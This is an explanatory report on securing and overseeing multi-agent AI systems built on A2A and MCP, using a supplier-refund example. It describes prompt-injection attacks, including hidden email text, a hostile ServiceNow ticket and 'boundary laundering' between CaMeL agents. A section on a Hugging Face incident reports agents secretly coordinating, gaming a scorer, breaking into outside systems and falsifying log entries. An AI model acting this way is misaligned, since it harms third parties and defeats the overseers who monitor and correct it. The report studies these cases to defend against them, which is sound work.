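Individual software kits are changing faster than the specification. Quarkus' *A2A Java SDK 1.2.0.Final released* lists a new check on whether a client may read a task its message refers to. The check appeared before Lotfi and colleagues published their findings, and it protects tasks, which already had owners, but not contexts.

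### What signatures prove

Microsoft (2026) presents the signed agent cards in A2A 1.0 as a way to verify identity cryptographically. The sender makes a digital signature with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A valid signature shows that the holder of the secret key signed the text and that nobody has changed it since.

A valid signature on a card doesn't show who holds the signing key. If the card also gives the address of the key used to check it, a forger can sign a false card and point to their own key. In their proposal for verified skills, Lotfi and colleagues therefore require clients to get keys from a source they already trust and to ignore any key address in the card.

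*Cryptographically Secure Agent-to-Agent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (Budzyn, Brodzik and Szczepkowski, 2026), a paper by researchers at the telecoms company Orange, extends this protection from cards to every message. On an ordinary secure web connection, only the server proves its identity. The client often sends a bearer token, a string that works for anyone who holds it, including a thief. The paper proposes mutual TLS, in which both sides prove their identity before either reads a message.

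Mutual TLS protects one connection at a time. When the orchestrator forwards a reply from the records agent to the payments agent, it can alter the reply even if both connections are secure. Budzyn and colleagues therefore put each message in a signed envelope that stays intact along the whole chain. The envelope needs a strict binary format because an agent that reads a text message and writes it out again may change its bytes and so invalidate the signature.

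With such an envelope, the payments agent could confirm that the records agent reported two charges in March. It would still refund money the company never took, because the records agent left out the word "provisional" before signing. Similarly, if the intake agent accepts the white text in the dishonest supplier's email, it signs the false confirmation as it would a true one.

Budzyn and colleagues also propose zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. For example, the orchestrator could prove that a refund is below the limit and goes to a listed supplier without disclosing the amount or the name. They acknowledge that a hallucinated or malicious message also yields a valid proof if it fits the rules, so the proofs limit the damage from such messages but don't prevent it. The paper presents an untested design, and Budzyn and colleagues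 expect that generating the proofs could add unacceptable delays to the time the models already take.

### How other protocols handle identity

Switching to another protocol wouldn't obviously help. Anbiaee and colleagues compared MCP, A2A, the Agent Network Protocol and Agora. They identified twelve risks and assessed the protocols' security during creation, operation and update. For MCP, these phases cover a server's life, from registering and configuring it to checking its access permissions after an update. Their ratings are judgements of likelihood and impact, and they added measurements only for MCP.

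A2A relies on OAuth 2.0 and signed tokens, which companies already use for other software. The Agent Network Protocol instead uses decentralised identifiers, which let an agent prove that it controls a key. This suits agents from companies that share no login service. But the identifier only confirms that the payments agent is dealing with the orchestrator, which was not in doubt. Budzyn and colleagues use the same kind of identifier in their design, with separate credentials that specify what each agent may do.

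The case for using Agora between strangers is the weakest, because its designers assumed that participants cooperate and didn't specify what an attacker might do. Anbiaee and colleagues found no rigorous security assessment of either Agora or the Agent Network Protocol. A2A may therefore have a longer list of known weaknesses only because more people have looked for them.

An agent can connect to several MCP servers at once, and the protocol doesn't require it to check which server a tool belongs to. If the ledger's server and an outside server both offer a function called "look up charge", the records agent may run the wrong one. Anbiaee and colleagues measured how often this happens under different rules for choosing between servers.

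### A token that names the whole chain

Lotfi and colleagues propose addressing the loss of identity with a signed token that travels with the work and names the original user and every agent that has passed the work on. They suggest building it on OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, an existing standard. Before delegating, an agent sends its token to an authorisation server, an ordinary program that issues tokens, and gets back a new one for the next step.

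Each new token should also grant no more access than the one before it. Otherwise the chain would record who asked for what without limiting what any agent could do. Each token should be accepted only by its intended recipient, so that an agent that receives one can't use it elsewhere.

In the refund case, the manager gives the orchestrator supplier 417's complaint, and the system issues four tokens.

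| From | Intended recipient | Names in the token | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | Orchestrator | Manager | Look up charges and refund up to 5,000 euros, for supplier 417 only |
| Orchestrator | Records agent | Manager, orchestrator | Read supplier 417's charges for March |
| Orchestrator | Payments agent | Manager, orchestrator | Make one refund of up to 1,840 euros to supplier 417 |
| Payments agent | Bank | Manager, orchestrator, payments agent | Make one transfer of 1,840 euros to the supplier's listed account |

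The supplier isn't listed among those who granted authority. Its email is a reason to consider a refund, but only the manager can authorise one.

If the trainee had started the case, the first token would have allowed at most 200 euros. The orchestrator then couldn't have obtained a token for 1,840 euros, even though the payment firm accepts up to 5,000 from it. The same rule stops the payments agent from asking for a transfer of 3,000 euros, because its token allows only 1,840.

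The records agent can't use its token to request a refund, since the token permits only reading and isn't intended for the payments agent. Lotfi and colleagues also want to tie each credential to a secret key held by the agent that presents it, so a thief who copies the credential can't use it without the key. When the bank's agent needs authorisation, its request would carry the chain of names, so the manager would see that it came from the bank's agent and not from the orchestrator.

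The token protects much less against planted instructions. In the ServiceNow case, a chain of names would have correctly shown the administrator, whose agent read the hostile ticket, but not the person who wrote the ticket. The attack would have failed if the token had allowed the agent only to read that one ticket. A token carrying all the administrator's rights would have let the attack through with a valid signature.

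A narrow permission therefore protects against planted text better than the list of names does. But if the orchestrator decides how narrow the permission is, the dishonest supplier can still succeed, because an orchestrator that accepts the false confirmation will request a token for exactly 1,840 euros. The manufacturer would do better to have the authorisation server check the ledger for two final charges before it issues the refund token. The server follows fixed rules, so white text in an email can't affect its decision.

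The rented payments agent adds a practical difficulty, because the payment firm has to accept and check the manufacturer's tokens. Lotfi and colleagues argue that the protocol should define the token, since the protection fails if any participant ignores the token. Until it does, the manufacturer would have to agree on a format with each outside firm, the kind of custom work A2A was meant to end.

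### NIST's work on agent identity

NIST is working on guidance that covers much of this, and in February 2026 its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) asked for comments on a proposed project. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action, how to handle work "on behalf of" someone else, and how to set least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict. They limited the first phase to agents inside organisations, excluding external agents from untrusted sources. The first phase therefore doesn't cover the hardest A2A case, in which an agent delegates to an unknown agent it found through an agent card.

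The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST's Ryan Galluzzo said in Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* that most respondents would rather adapt existing standards than invent new ones. He also said that standards are normally much more mature when the centre starts this kind of project.

In its August post, NIST said that many of the problems have troubled identity management for decades. According to @IT's summary, the possible remedies include Transaction Tokens, which carry authorisation details along a chain of calls. This resembles the fix that Lotfi and colleagues want for A2A. In September, NIST (2026) finalised separate guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse.

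*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed on 27 October with ten design principles. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, they treat each agent as having its own accountable identity, which an investigator can trace back to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and easy to revoke. The principles also separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try, much as the authorisation server does in the refund case. In NIST's view, stopping a confused deputy requires combining delegation, least privilege, that separation, and access decisions that follow fixed rules.

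NIST accepts that current standards and technology don't meet all ten principles. It plans demonstrations in companies and for consumers, followed by a practice guide with worked technical examples. In November, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (SI, "super intelligence", is now US federal agencies' term for AI) still listed the project's status as "Soliciting Comments", with a draft project description yet to come. A company that connects agents this year can use the principles as a checklist, but it will have to design the tokens itself.

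## What people can see and stop when agents talk to each other

Suppose an accountant at the manufacturer notices the refund of 1,840 euros and suspects a mistake. The explanation is in the messages between the agents. Whether she can find it, and whether anybody could have prevented the payment, depends on four separate abilities:

- seeing what the agents sent one another, and not only the final receipt
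- understanding what the messages meant and whether they were accurate
- tracing the payment back to the email and the ledger entry that led to it
- stopping the payment before the money leaves the bank

A company can have some of these without the others. For example, the accountant could open every message in the case and still not notice that the word "provisional" was missing until she compared the records agent's reply with the ledger.

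The number of messages makes this harder. If the manufacturer handles 300 refunds a day and each takes ten messages, an employee who spends 15 seconds per message needs 12.5 hours to read a day's worth.

| Ability | What weakens it in the refund system |
|---|---|
| Seeing | Nobody can read 3,000 messages a day, and the rented payments agent shows only its status and results |
| Understanding | Many messages summarise earlier ones, and a hurried reader has no time to check them against the ledger |
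| Tracing | The ledger lookup is in the MCP log, the refund request in the A2A log and the transfer in the payment firm's records |
| Stopping | The agents may finish a refund before an employee opens the first message |

### What to record about a handoff

Tracing is much easier when one record covers both protocols. *Public-Sharing Labels and Verbatim Field Egress in an MCP-to-A2A Agent Configuration* (Mahapatra, 2026) describes test software that keeps such a record. It lists, in order, an agent's tool requests, the results, its messages to another agent, the work that comes back and every change in the task's state. The record was fairly easy to produce because both protocols ran on one machine. For a similar record, the manufacturer would have to combine its own logs and persuade the payment firm to use the same case number.

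For the request that the orchestrator sends to the payments agent, a useful record would contain the following.

| What to record | In the refund case |
|---|---|
| A case number that every log shares | The refund case, with the A2A task ID |
| Who started the work and who passed it on | The manager, then the orchestrator |
| Sender, recipient and time | Orchestrator to payments agent, by a clock that all the logs use |
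| The exact message and its attachments | The refund request and the ledger extract |
| The source of each claim | The supplier's email and both ledger entries, including the word "provisional" |
| The permission used | One refund of up to 1,840 euros to this supplier |
| The actions that followed | The payment, its status and the receipt |
| Any approval, and what the approver saw | The manager's decision and the text of the request |
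| The software involved | The model and the version of its instructions |

The source of each claim is probably the most valuable entry and the easiest to forget. Without it, the accountant can see that the orchestrator labeled the charge a "confirmed duplicate" but can't tell why it did.

### Oversharing

An agent overshares when it passes on more confidential data than the task needs, which can happen without an attack. The payments agent needs only an amount, a supplier and an invoice number, but the orchestrator might attach the supplier's whole account history because it was in the records agent's reply. The refund would still go through correctly, but the payment firm would have a copy of the history.

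*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) describes a healthcare system in which a scheduling agent returned a clean appointment confirmation, although its message to another agent had contained the patient's complete medical record.

To measure leaks of confidential details, researchers wrote 1,000 tasks from healthcare, finance, law and corporate administration. A typical task came with 29 confidential details, but the agents needed only three. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, worked on the tasks alone or in groups under a coordinator. The researchers then checked nearly 5,000 runs for leaks.

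| Where the researchers looked | Runs with at least one leak |
|---|---|
| Final output of a single agent | 43.2% |
| Final output of a group | 27.2% |
| Messages within a group | 68.8% |
| A group's shared memory | 46.7% |
| Any of the three places in a group | 68.9% |

In the benchmark, groups of agents leaked confidential data in their final outputs less often than single agents did, but leaks inside the groups were far more common. A company that checked only final outputs would miss those internal leaks and conclude that groups protect confidential data better. The difference in final outputs may be partly due to the tasks, because the benchmark gives 400 tasks to single agents and a different 600 to groups.

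In El Yagoubi and colleagues' study, 68.9% of group runs leaked information somewhere, and 27.2% leaked it in the output. A review of outputs alone would therefore have missed the leaks in 41.7% of all group runs, or about 61% of the runs that leaked. The abstract understates this result by saying that such a review misses 41.7% of violations.

However, the rates for internal messages may be too high. Half the tasks included an attack, so the figures don't measure ordinary oversharing alone. The paper also defines a leak in two ways. One definition counts only details the task doesn't need, while the other counts every confidential detail in an internal message, which would make it a leak for a scheduling agent to pass on the patient's name.

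A message that stays inside a company does less harm than one that reaches an outsider. El Yagoubi and colleagues still count internal leaks, because each copy gives an attacker another place to look and data protection law can limit sharing within an organisation too.

In a test of detection methods, simple filters that searched for planted markers and recognisable formats, such as credit card numbers, caught 18% of these leaks. Most of the others were paraphrases, such as a reworded diagnosis, and the researchers needed a language model to find them.

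The record of a handoff contains the exact message, so it can leak too. The manufacturer could keep only a reference to the ledger entry in the general log and store the full text where only a few employees can open it.

### Labels on confidential records

Mahapatra tested how labels such as "confidential" affect what an agent passes from MCP to A2A. In each trial, an agent read an invented customer record over MCP, then either sent a message to a remote agent over A2A or stopped. Its instructions forbade sending confidential, internal or sensitive content without explicit authorisation.

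Each record had three versions that differed only in the label at the top: "CONFIDENTIAL - INTERNAL ONLY", "PUBLIC - OK TO SHARE" or no label. Four models were each tested four times on every version of ten records, for a total of 480 trials. A trial counted as a disclosure if the agent's message contained an exact copy of any of six values, including the customer's name, an internal note and a login token.

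| Model | Confidential label | No label | Public label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 10 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 of 40 | 5 of 40 | 37 of 40 |

Claude Sonnet 5 disclosed more with the public label on all ten records. It usually stopped when that label was missing, but whenever it did send a message, it copied at least one value. GPT-5.6 Luna sent a message in nearly every trial and rarely copied anything. A company that monitored only how often its agents contacted outsiders would consider Luna the greater risk, although Claude disclosed more.

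Sharing a record marked as public isn't necessarily a mistake. But the label is only text, and an internal note and a login token don't belong in a public record. If an employee mislabels a record, or an attacker edits one, an agent might send out data it would otherwise withhold.

The study can't show whether the confidential label protects anything, because the models disclosed almost nothing without a label, so adding one could hardly reduce disclosure. It also doesn't count paraphrases, which made up 82% of the leaks detected in AgentLeak. Mahapatra's rates are much lower than AgentLeak's, but the models were newer, the task was simpler and only exact copies counted. It is unclear how much of the difference comes from better models.

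### The Hugging Face incident

A company can only log the channels it knows about. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI set up a channel that nobody had given them. This happened during a cybersecurity evaluation, not a business deployment, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do.

The evaluation organisation METR and a researcher from Redwood Research examined the incident on OpenAI's premises. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

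The agents had to break into test software through a particular weakness, and some of the tasks were apparently impossible. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Many agents looked for a way to trick the automated scorer instead. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers.

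The board let the agents do things that none could have done alone. One agent assigned work to hundreds of others, and some agents put their own tasks at risk by running experiments to get information for the group.

OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official collaboration tool. It believes this training led them to communicate through improvised channels as well, and that later training reinforced the habit. In one training run behind the main model in the attack, the rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

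A refund system is unlikely to behave the same way. An internal research model that OpenAI hadn't intended to release accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. In OpenAI's preliminary tests, a model's tendency to break into outside systems could fall by a factor of more than 100 when it ran with the instructions and software that customers get. OpenAI has an interest in that result, but some reduction is plausible.

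The conditions behind the message board can still arise in an office. If the records agent has to find an invoice number that doesn't exist and can write to a folder that other agents read, it has a reason to ask them for help and a place to do it. Agents might also coordinate covertly, in messages that look ordinary to anyone who reads the log.

### Warnings before the attack

OpenAI had several chances to step in, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) points out. The dates come from OpenAI's report.

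| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent use an improvised message board |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff linked it to an evaluation in which agents used such a board, and the on-call team advised that the run didn't have to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff found that agents had taken over an internal service and shut it down |
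| 7 to 8 July | Cyber evaluations resumed, and agents started a new board |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 to 20 July | A new alert led OpenAI to the connection, and it stopped the evaluation |

On 27 June, staff could see the activity, had traced it to the right evaluation and could have ended the run, but they didn't understand what the activity meant. According to OpenAI, leaders responsible for incident response still hadn't grasped the importance of the messages in early July. More logging would probably not have changed their decision.

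Tracing the attack across two companies took longer. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on another company's service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its own investigation had found the address of an OpenAI server. The companies realised they were investigating the same attack only when they compared these findings.

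Hugging Face and OpenAI have since tried to respond faster. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that a serious alert now reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour, and expects them to pause the work if they can't confirm within another 30 minutes that an urgent alert is false.

The agents posted about ten messages a minute on average, so they could have added roughly 300 during a half-hour wait. That wait is short for an attack that lasts days, but far too long for a refund, which the manufacturer can stop only before the payment.

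### Reading the messages afterwards

Three investigators from METR and Redwood spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts to analyze, many of them millions of tokens long. They couldn't read everything, so they had AI agents do much of the analysis. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of reports, which the investigators describe as often unreliable.

In one case, an agent submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code with a description that made it seem harmless. The AI reviewer didn't make the deception clear in its account. A second reviewer suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

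The reviewers ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had also taken part in the attack. METR found no case of the reviewers lying but couldn't rule it out. The manufacturer would run a similar risk if it used a refund agent's own model to review the refund messages.

The agents' vocabulary was another obstacle. They called an agent "poisoned" if it had seen an answer obtained in a forbidden way, because they expected the scorer to disqualify it. An investigator who saw the word in a single message could easily think that agent had been attacked.

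The records also gave no times for individual actions, so METR had to reconstruct the order of events. Most transcripts were missing a small part of the agent's activity, and over 7% contained entries that agents had deliberately falsified. The falsifications METR found were small experiments and easy to spot.

OpenAI writes that none of the manipulation it observed affected the logs its scorers and monitors use. It is unclear how that fits with the falsified entries in METR's transcripts, unless the two reports refer to different records. Either way, a company would do well to have the tool record what it did in a log that no agent can edit, rather than rely on an agent's account.

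### Why frequent approval requests lose value

A company can also make an agent wait until a person approves an action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the main weakness of this as approval fatigue, in which people who get many requests stop paying close attention to them.

If one refund in a thousand is wrong, an employee who approves all of them unread is right 99.9% of the time. Reading each request takes effort and hardly ever changes the outcome, so the employee has little reason to keep doing it.

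The best measurements come from programming. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's programming agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure proves little by itself. But Anthropic also had a research firm run an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which the firm replaced one ordinary request per session with a clearly dangerous command.

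Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected the dangerous command. They caught about 17% of these commands early in a session, and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers caught only six that the check missed, so using both would have stopped 943 (89.6%).

Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making the automated check its default, so it had an interest in the results. The testers worked in a practice environment where a mistake couldn't damage their own projects, which may have made them less careful. An accountant responsible for the company's money might do considerably better than 13.6%. The decline over a session is harder to attribute to low stakes, since the stakes were the same throughout.

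Some people also switch the requests off. A quarter of interactive sessions with the programming agent start in a mode that skips them.

People seem to pay more attention when a decision is larger. The same users evidently read the plans that the agent presents for approval, because they reject 39% of them. Some of those rejections are surely matters of taste, so the figure doesn't show that people catch 39% of bad plans.

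Paying attention isn't enough if the request leaves out important information. Even a careful manager would probably approve a refund for a "confirmed duplicate charge" unless the request also showed the ledger entry. In a longer chain of agents, the manager may not even know which agent is making the request.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk systems, which face its strictest duties. These include AI used for recruitment, managing workers, assessing creditworthiness and pricing life and health insurance, as well as AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. Supplier refunds aren't on the list, but a group of agents that screens job applicants is probably covered.

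Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- stay aware of their own tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret that output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse it
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure

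The organisation that uses the system has to give this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. High-risk systems must also log events automatically, and the organisation has to keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

Article 14 doesn't mention messages between agents. But a recruiter can hardly interpret a ranking of applicants if one agent summarised the CVs, another scored the summaries and the recruiter sees only the scores. The duty to interrupt is also harder to meet with several agents than with one, since work may continue at another company after the first agent stops.

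These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* notes that the core requirements stayed the same. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the new dates are fixed and don't depend on when technical standards are ready, so companies shouldn't plan on another delay. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (3 December 2026) gives the same dates.

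A high-risk system in use before its compliance date generally falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Adding an agent that takes over part of the decision might be such a change, so a company that plans to expand an older system should get legal advice first.

A system can still be classed as high-risk even if an employee signs off on each decision. According to Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026), the test in the European Commission's draft guidance is how much the system actually influences the decision. An employer whose recruiters approve nearly every ranking the agents produce would have trouble arguing that the recruiters make the decisions.

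## Controls on agent communication and what they cost

People can't read every message between agents, so the manufacturer has to decide in advance what those messages can cause. It can restrict which agents can contact each other, what they may write, what they may do after reading a message and how much they may spend. Each restriction also hinders some legitimate work.

### Limits on contact

In the ServiceNow attack, the agent that read the ticket could recruit the record agent because both belonged to the same team. AppOmni advises companies to limit each team to the agents needed for one task. Splitting a team of twelve agents into four teams of three reduces the possible routes between agents from 66 to twelve, and an agent that follows a planted instruction can then recruit only two others.

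Separating agents into teams doesn't protect the connections that remain. The dishonest supplier's white text still travels from the intake agent to the orchestrator and on to the payments agent, and the refund system needs both connections. AppOmni acknowledges that separate teams limit the damage without removing the risk. Some tasks also go unfinished, because an agent with an unexpected problem can't look for another agent that could solve it. Somebody has to update the teams whenever the work changes.

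Letting agents choose their own partners is even riskier when the partners are unfamiliar. In *A2ASecBench*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2026) gave an agent eleven agent cards, one genuine and ten close imitations. Averaged over several models, the agent failed to pick the genuine card about 82% of the time, only slightly better than the 91% failure rate expected from choosing at random.

A fixed list of approved agents avoids that choice, but a person has to vet every new partner. The list also can't protect the company from an approved partner with hidden functions. In the same tests, the system never detected such an agent, and its presence lowered the score on ordinary finance tasks from 0.962 to 0.749.

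### Three fields instead of a summary

Suppose the manufacturer lets the intake agent send only an invoice number, an amount and a reason code. An ordinary program checks the three fields and rejects anything that doesn't fit.

| Field | Accepted values |
|---|---|
| Invoice number | Six digits |
| Amount | 0.01 to 5,000.00 euros |
| Reason code | One of eight, such as "double charge", "wrong price" or "other" |

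The white text told the intake agent to report that the accounts department had confirmed the claim. None of the fields can hold that statement, so the orchestrator never receives it and asks the records agent as usual. The check also stops false error messages and text that copies itself from agent to agent. All the fields together can carry about 42 bits, roughly five characters of ordinary text, which is too little for an instruction. Adding a free-text "comments" field would remove this protection.

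The program still accepts a false amount if it is a valid number, for example when the supplier invents a double charge of 1,840 euros or gets the intake agent to enter 4,000. The supplier could also give the number of an invoice with a real double charge that the company has already refunded. To catch these claims, the manufacturer has to compare the amount with the ledger and with earlier refunds, which a fixed format makes easier.

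The main drawback is that agents can't pass on information that has no field. The email's mention of a credit note for half the amount would be lost here too, unless the intake agent chose "other" and sent the case to an employee. If one in ten of the 300 daily cases goes to an employee and each takes four minutes, the company pays for two hours of work a day.

The check also has to be mandatory. *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (2025) tested several protocols and found that one, ACP, leaked data and failed to keep messages intact in its less strict settings.

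### Limits on action

Once an agent has read an outsider's text, the system can remove its more dangerous permissions for the rest of the job. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, calls this a fence and uses Isabelle/HOL, software that checks mathematical proofs, to prove what it guarantees. If the agent follows a plan it fixed before reading anything untrusted, and the system then withdraws every tool an injected instruction could call and never restores them, the injection can't reveal anything to the attacker that the plan couldn't have revealed.

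The proof assumes that each injection makes a single tool call and that the attacker can't time the agent's actions. It covers information leaks but not harmful actions such as a false refund, and it doesn't cover multi-agent systems.

The fence also has to come before the agent reads any untrusted text. In one of Dongol's examples, the agent reads an email, loses its right to send messages, and then reads a secret. An instruction in the email can still make the agent send out whatever was already in its memory before the fence takes effect.

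A fence doesn't stop an agent from doing its job if the job is only to summarise an email for its user. But the refund system has to pay after reading an email, so a fence around payments would stop genuine refunds too. Dongol points out that a system that refuses every action also counts as secure under the definition, so a company has to test separately whether its agents still finish their work.

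When an agent must act after reading untrusted text, a person can approve the action, but the approval should be specific. In another of Dongol's examples, a user approves an email reply, and the system treats this as permission to send the next email, whatever it contains. An injected instruction uses up that permission by sending private data, and the system then blocks the user's own reply. If the approval covers only the exact message, the private data can't go out. Likewise, the manager should approve a refund of 1,840 euros to supplier 417's listed account, not "the next refund".

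Payments, deletions and external emails are the obvious actions to require approval for. AppOmni recommends a supervised mode for tools that change records or send email. It also warns of a ServiceNow setting, off by default, that makes all of an agent's tools run unsupervised if any one of them does.

Internal email isn't automatically safe either. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) note in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that an attacker could have an assistant email a colleague and ask them to approve something sensitive. They also warn that even a careful reviewer may miss data hidden in an email as non-printing characters.

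If each approval takes three minutes, approving 300 refunds a day takes 15 hours of work. If only 20 of them exceed 1,000 euros, requiring approval just for those cuts the work to one hour and should reduce approval fatigue. A dishonest supplier could stay under the threshold by making several claims of 990 euros, so the manufacturer would also need to limit each supplier's total refunds.

### Filters for injected text

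Li and colleagues tested NeMo Guardrails, a widely used set of filters from NVIDIA, on demonstration software from the A2A project that they had adapted to travel, healthcare and finance. Without NeMo Guardrails, all four attacks in this table succeeded every time.

| Attack | Success rate with the filter on |
|---|---|
| Opening many tasks that wait for an answer and never answering | 85–91% |
| Sending agents round in a circle | 66–73% |
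| Getting an agent to open an internal address | 23–48% |
| Hiding a script in a result that the user's browser will display | 91–94% |

The filter did best against internal addresses, which have a recognisable form. It did badly against the flood of unanswered tasks, where each message looks normal and the harm comes only from the number of messages. It also sat between the user and the system, so it didn't check messages between agents. The results are better evidence of the limits of text filters than of how well NeMo detects injections.

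Defences against injections can also fail. Dongol cites work by Nasr and colleagues in which attackers got past twelve recent defences against injections and related attacks by adapting their texts. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a weakness in filters that make one yes-or-no decision per message. An attacker can put a legitimate question and a hostile one in the same message, and the filter may let both through because the first is harmless.

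A filter also blocks some legitimate messages. Suppose one in a thousand supplier emails contains an attack, and the manufacturer's filter catches 95% of the attacks but wrongly flags 1% of the legitimate emails. If the manufacturer receives 300 emails a day, the filter raises about three false alarms a day, or about ten for every attack it catches. Employees who check the alarms may soon assume they are all false.

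Filters are still worth having because a company can add one without redesigning its agents, and Bedrock's filter stopped every attack that Unit 42 had prepared for the unprotected system. But the manufacturer shouldn't rely on a filter to protect the payment.

### Six designs that restrict untrusted text

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues assume that some prompt injections will fool the model. They argue that once an agent has read untrusted text, the system should make it impossible for that text to trigger an action with serious consequences. They describe six designs that do this, all of which give up some flexibility.

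| Design | How it works | What still passes | What the company loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | A wrong choice from the list | Requests that nobody anticipated |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before it reads untrusted data | False content inside a planned call | The ability to change course |
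| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns only a restricted answer, such as yes or no | A wrong answer about that document | Tasks that don't divide this way |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while another reads untrusted text and has no tools | Altered content in what the second model returns | Plans that depend on what the text says |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, which then runs on the untrusted data | Altered content, as above | Steps that the program didn't anticipate |
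| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Injections in the data it retrieves | Details of the request that the answer may need |

In one of their examples, which is similar to the refund case, an agent has to find this month's invoices among a set of files and email them to the accounts department. In the map-reduce design, a separate model reads each file and reports only whether it is an invoice. A malicious file can trick that model into classifying it as an invoice, but it can't make the agent search for other files. The attacker gains very little, since sending a real invoice would have had the same effect.

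Limiting an agent to a few harmless-looking tools is a weaker protection. For example, a prompt injection could make an assistant that is only allowed to find and move files find confidential ones and move them to a public folder, without either tool exceeding its permissions.

### CaMeL and the gap between agents

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, combines the dual LLM design with a program written in advance. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it works for one agent:

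1. A planning model reads the user's request and a description of the tools, and writes a short program.
2. Ordinary software, called an interpreter, runs the program. It stores the tools' results without showing them to the planning model.
3. When a step involves understanding text, such as summarising an email, the program gives the text to a second model that has no tools.
4. The interpreter tracks where each value came from. It can refuse a tool call that breaks a rule, for instance one that would send private data to someone who may not read it.

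A planted instruction can then alter a value or affect which of the program's prepared branches runs, but it can't add a step.

This protection fails when one CaMeL agent writes to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system with a database agent, an orchestrator and a notification agent, and asked it to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. They had hidden in the database an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The database agent and the orchestrator followed their programs correctly, but the orchestrator's program put the summary, with the hidden instruction, into its request to the notification agent. That agent's planning model treated the whole request as coming from its user and wrote a program that also sent the email.

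All three agents worked as designed, but text that was untrusted in one agent became an instruction in the next. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering". They also prove that in any hierarchy of CaMeL agents with a tool that returns untrusted text, some user request will let that text influence an agent's plan, provided the agents can pass one tool's result to another.

The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into an instruction and a set of values. The receiving agent's planning model sees only the instruction, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's result. In the refund case, the orchestrator would send "refund the given amount to the given supplier", with 1,840 and 417 as separate values. Any white text would stay inside a value that the payments agent's planning model never reads. A false amount would still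 pass, as it would with the three fields.

### What multi-CaMeL costs

Peters-Gill and colleagues measured task completion on two benchmarks. AssetOpsBench has 112 usable tasks about industrial equipment. MultiAgentDojo, which they built from an older single-agent benchmark, has 97 tasks involving email, banking, Slack and travel. They also ran 949 attacks on each model in MultiAgentDojo. All figures in the table are percentages.

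| Model | Equipment tasks, without → with multi-CaMeL | Office tasks, without → with multi-CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4 → 67.9 | 69.1 → 52.6 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5 → 79.5 | 86.6 → 66.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2 → 48.2 | 78.4 → 24.7 | 36.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9 → 50.9 | 76.3 → 26.8 | 24.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 64.3 → 26.8 | 27.8 → 7.2 | 2.1 |

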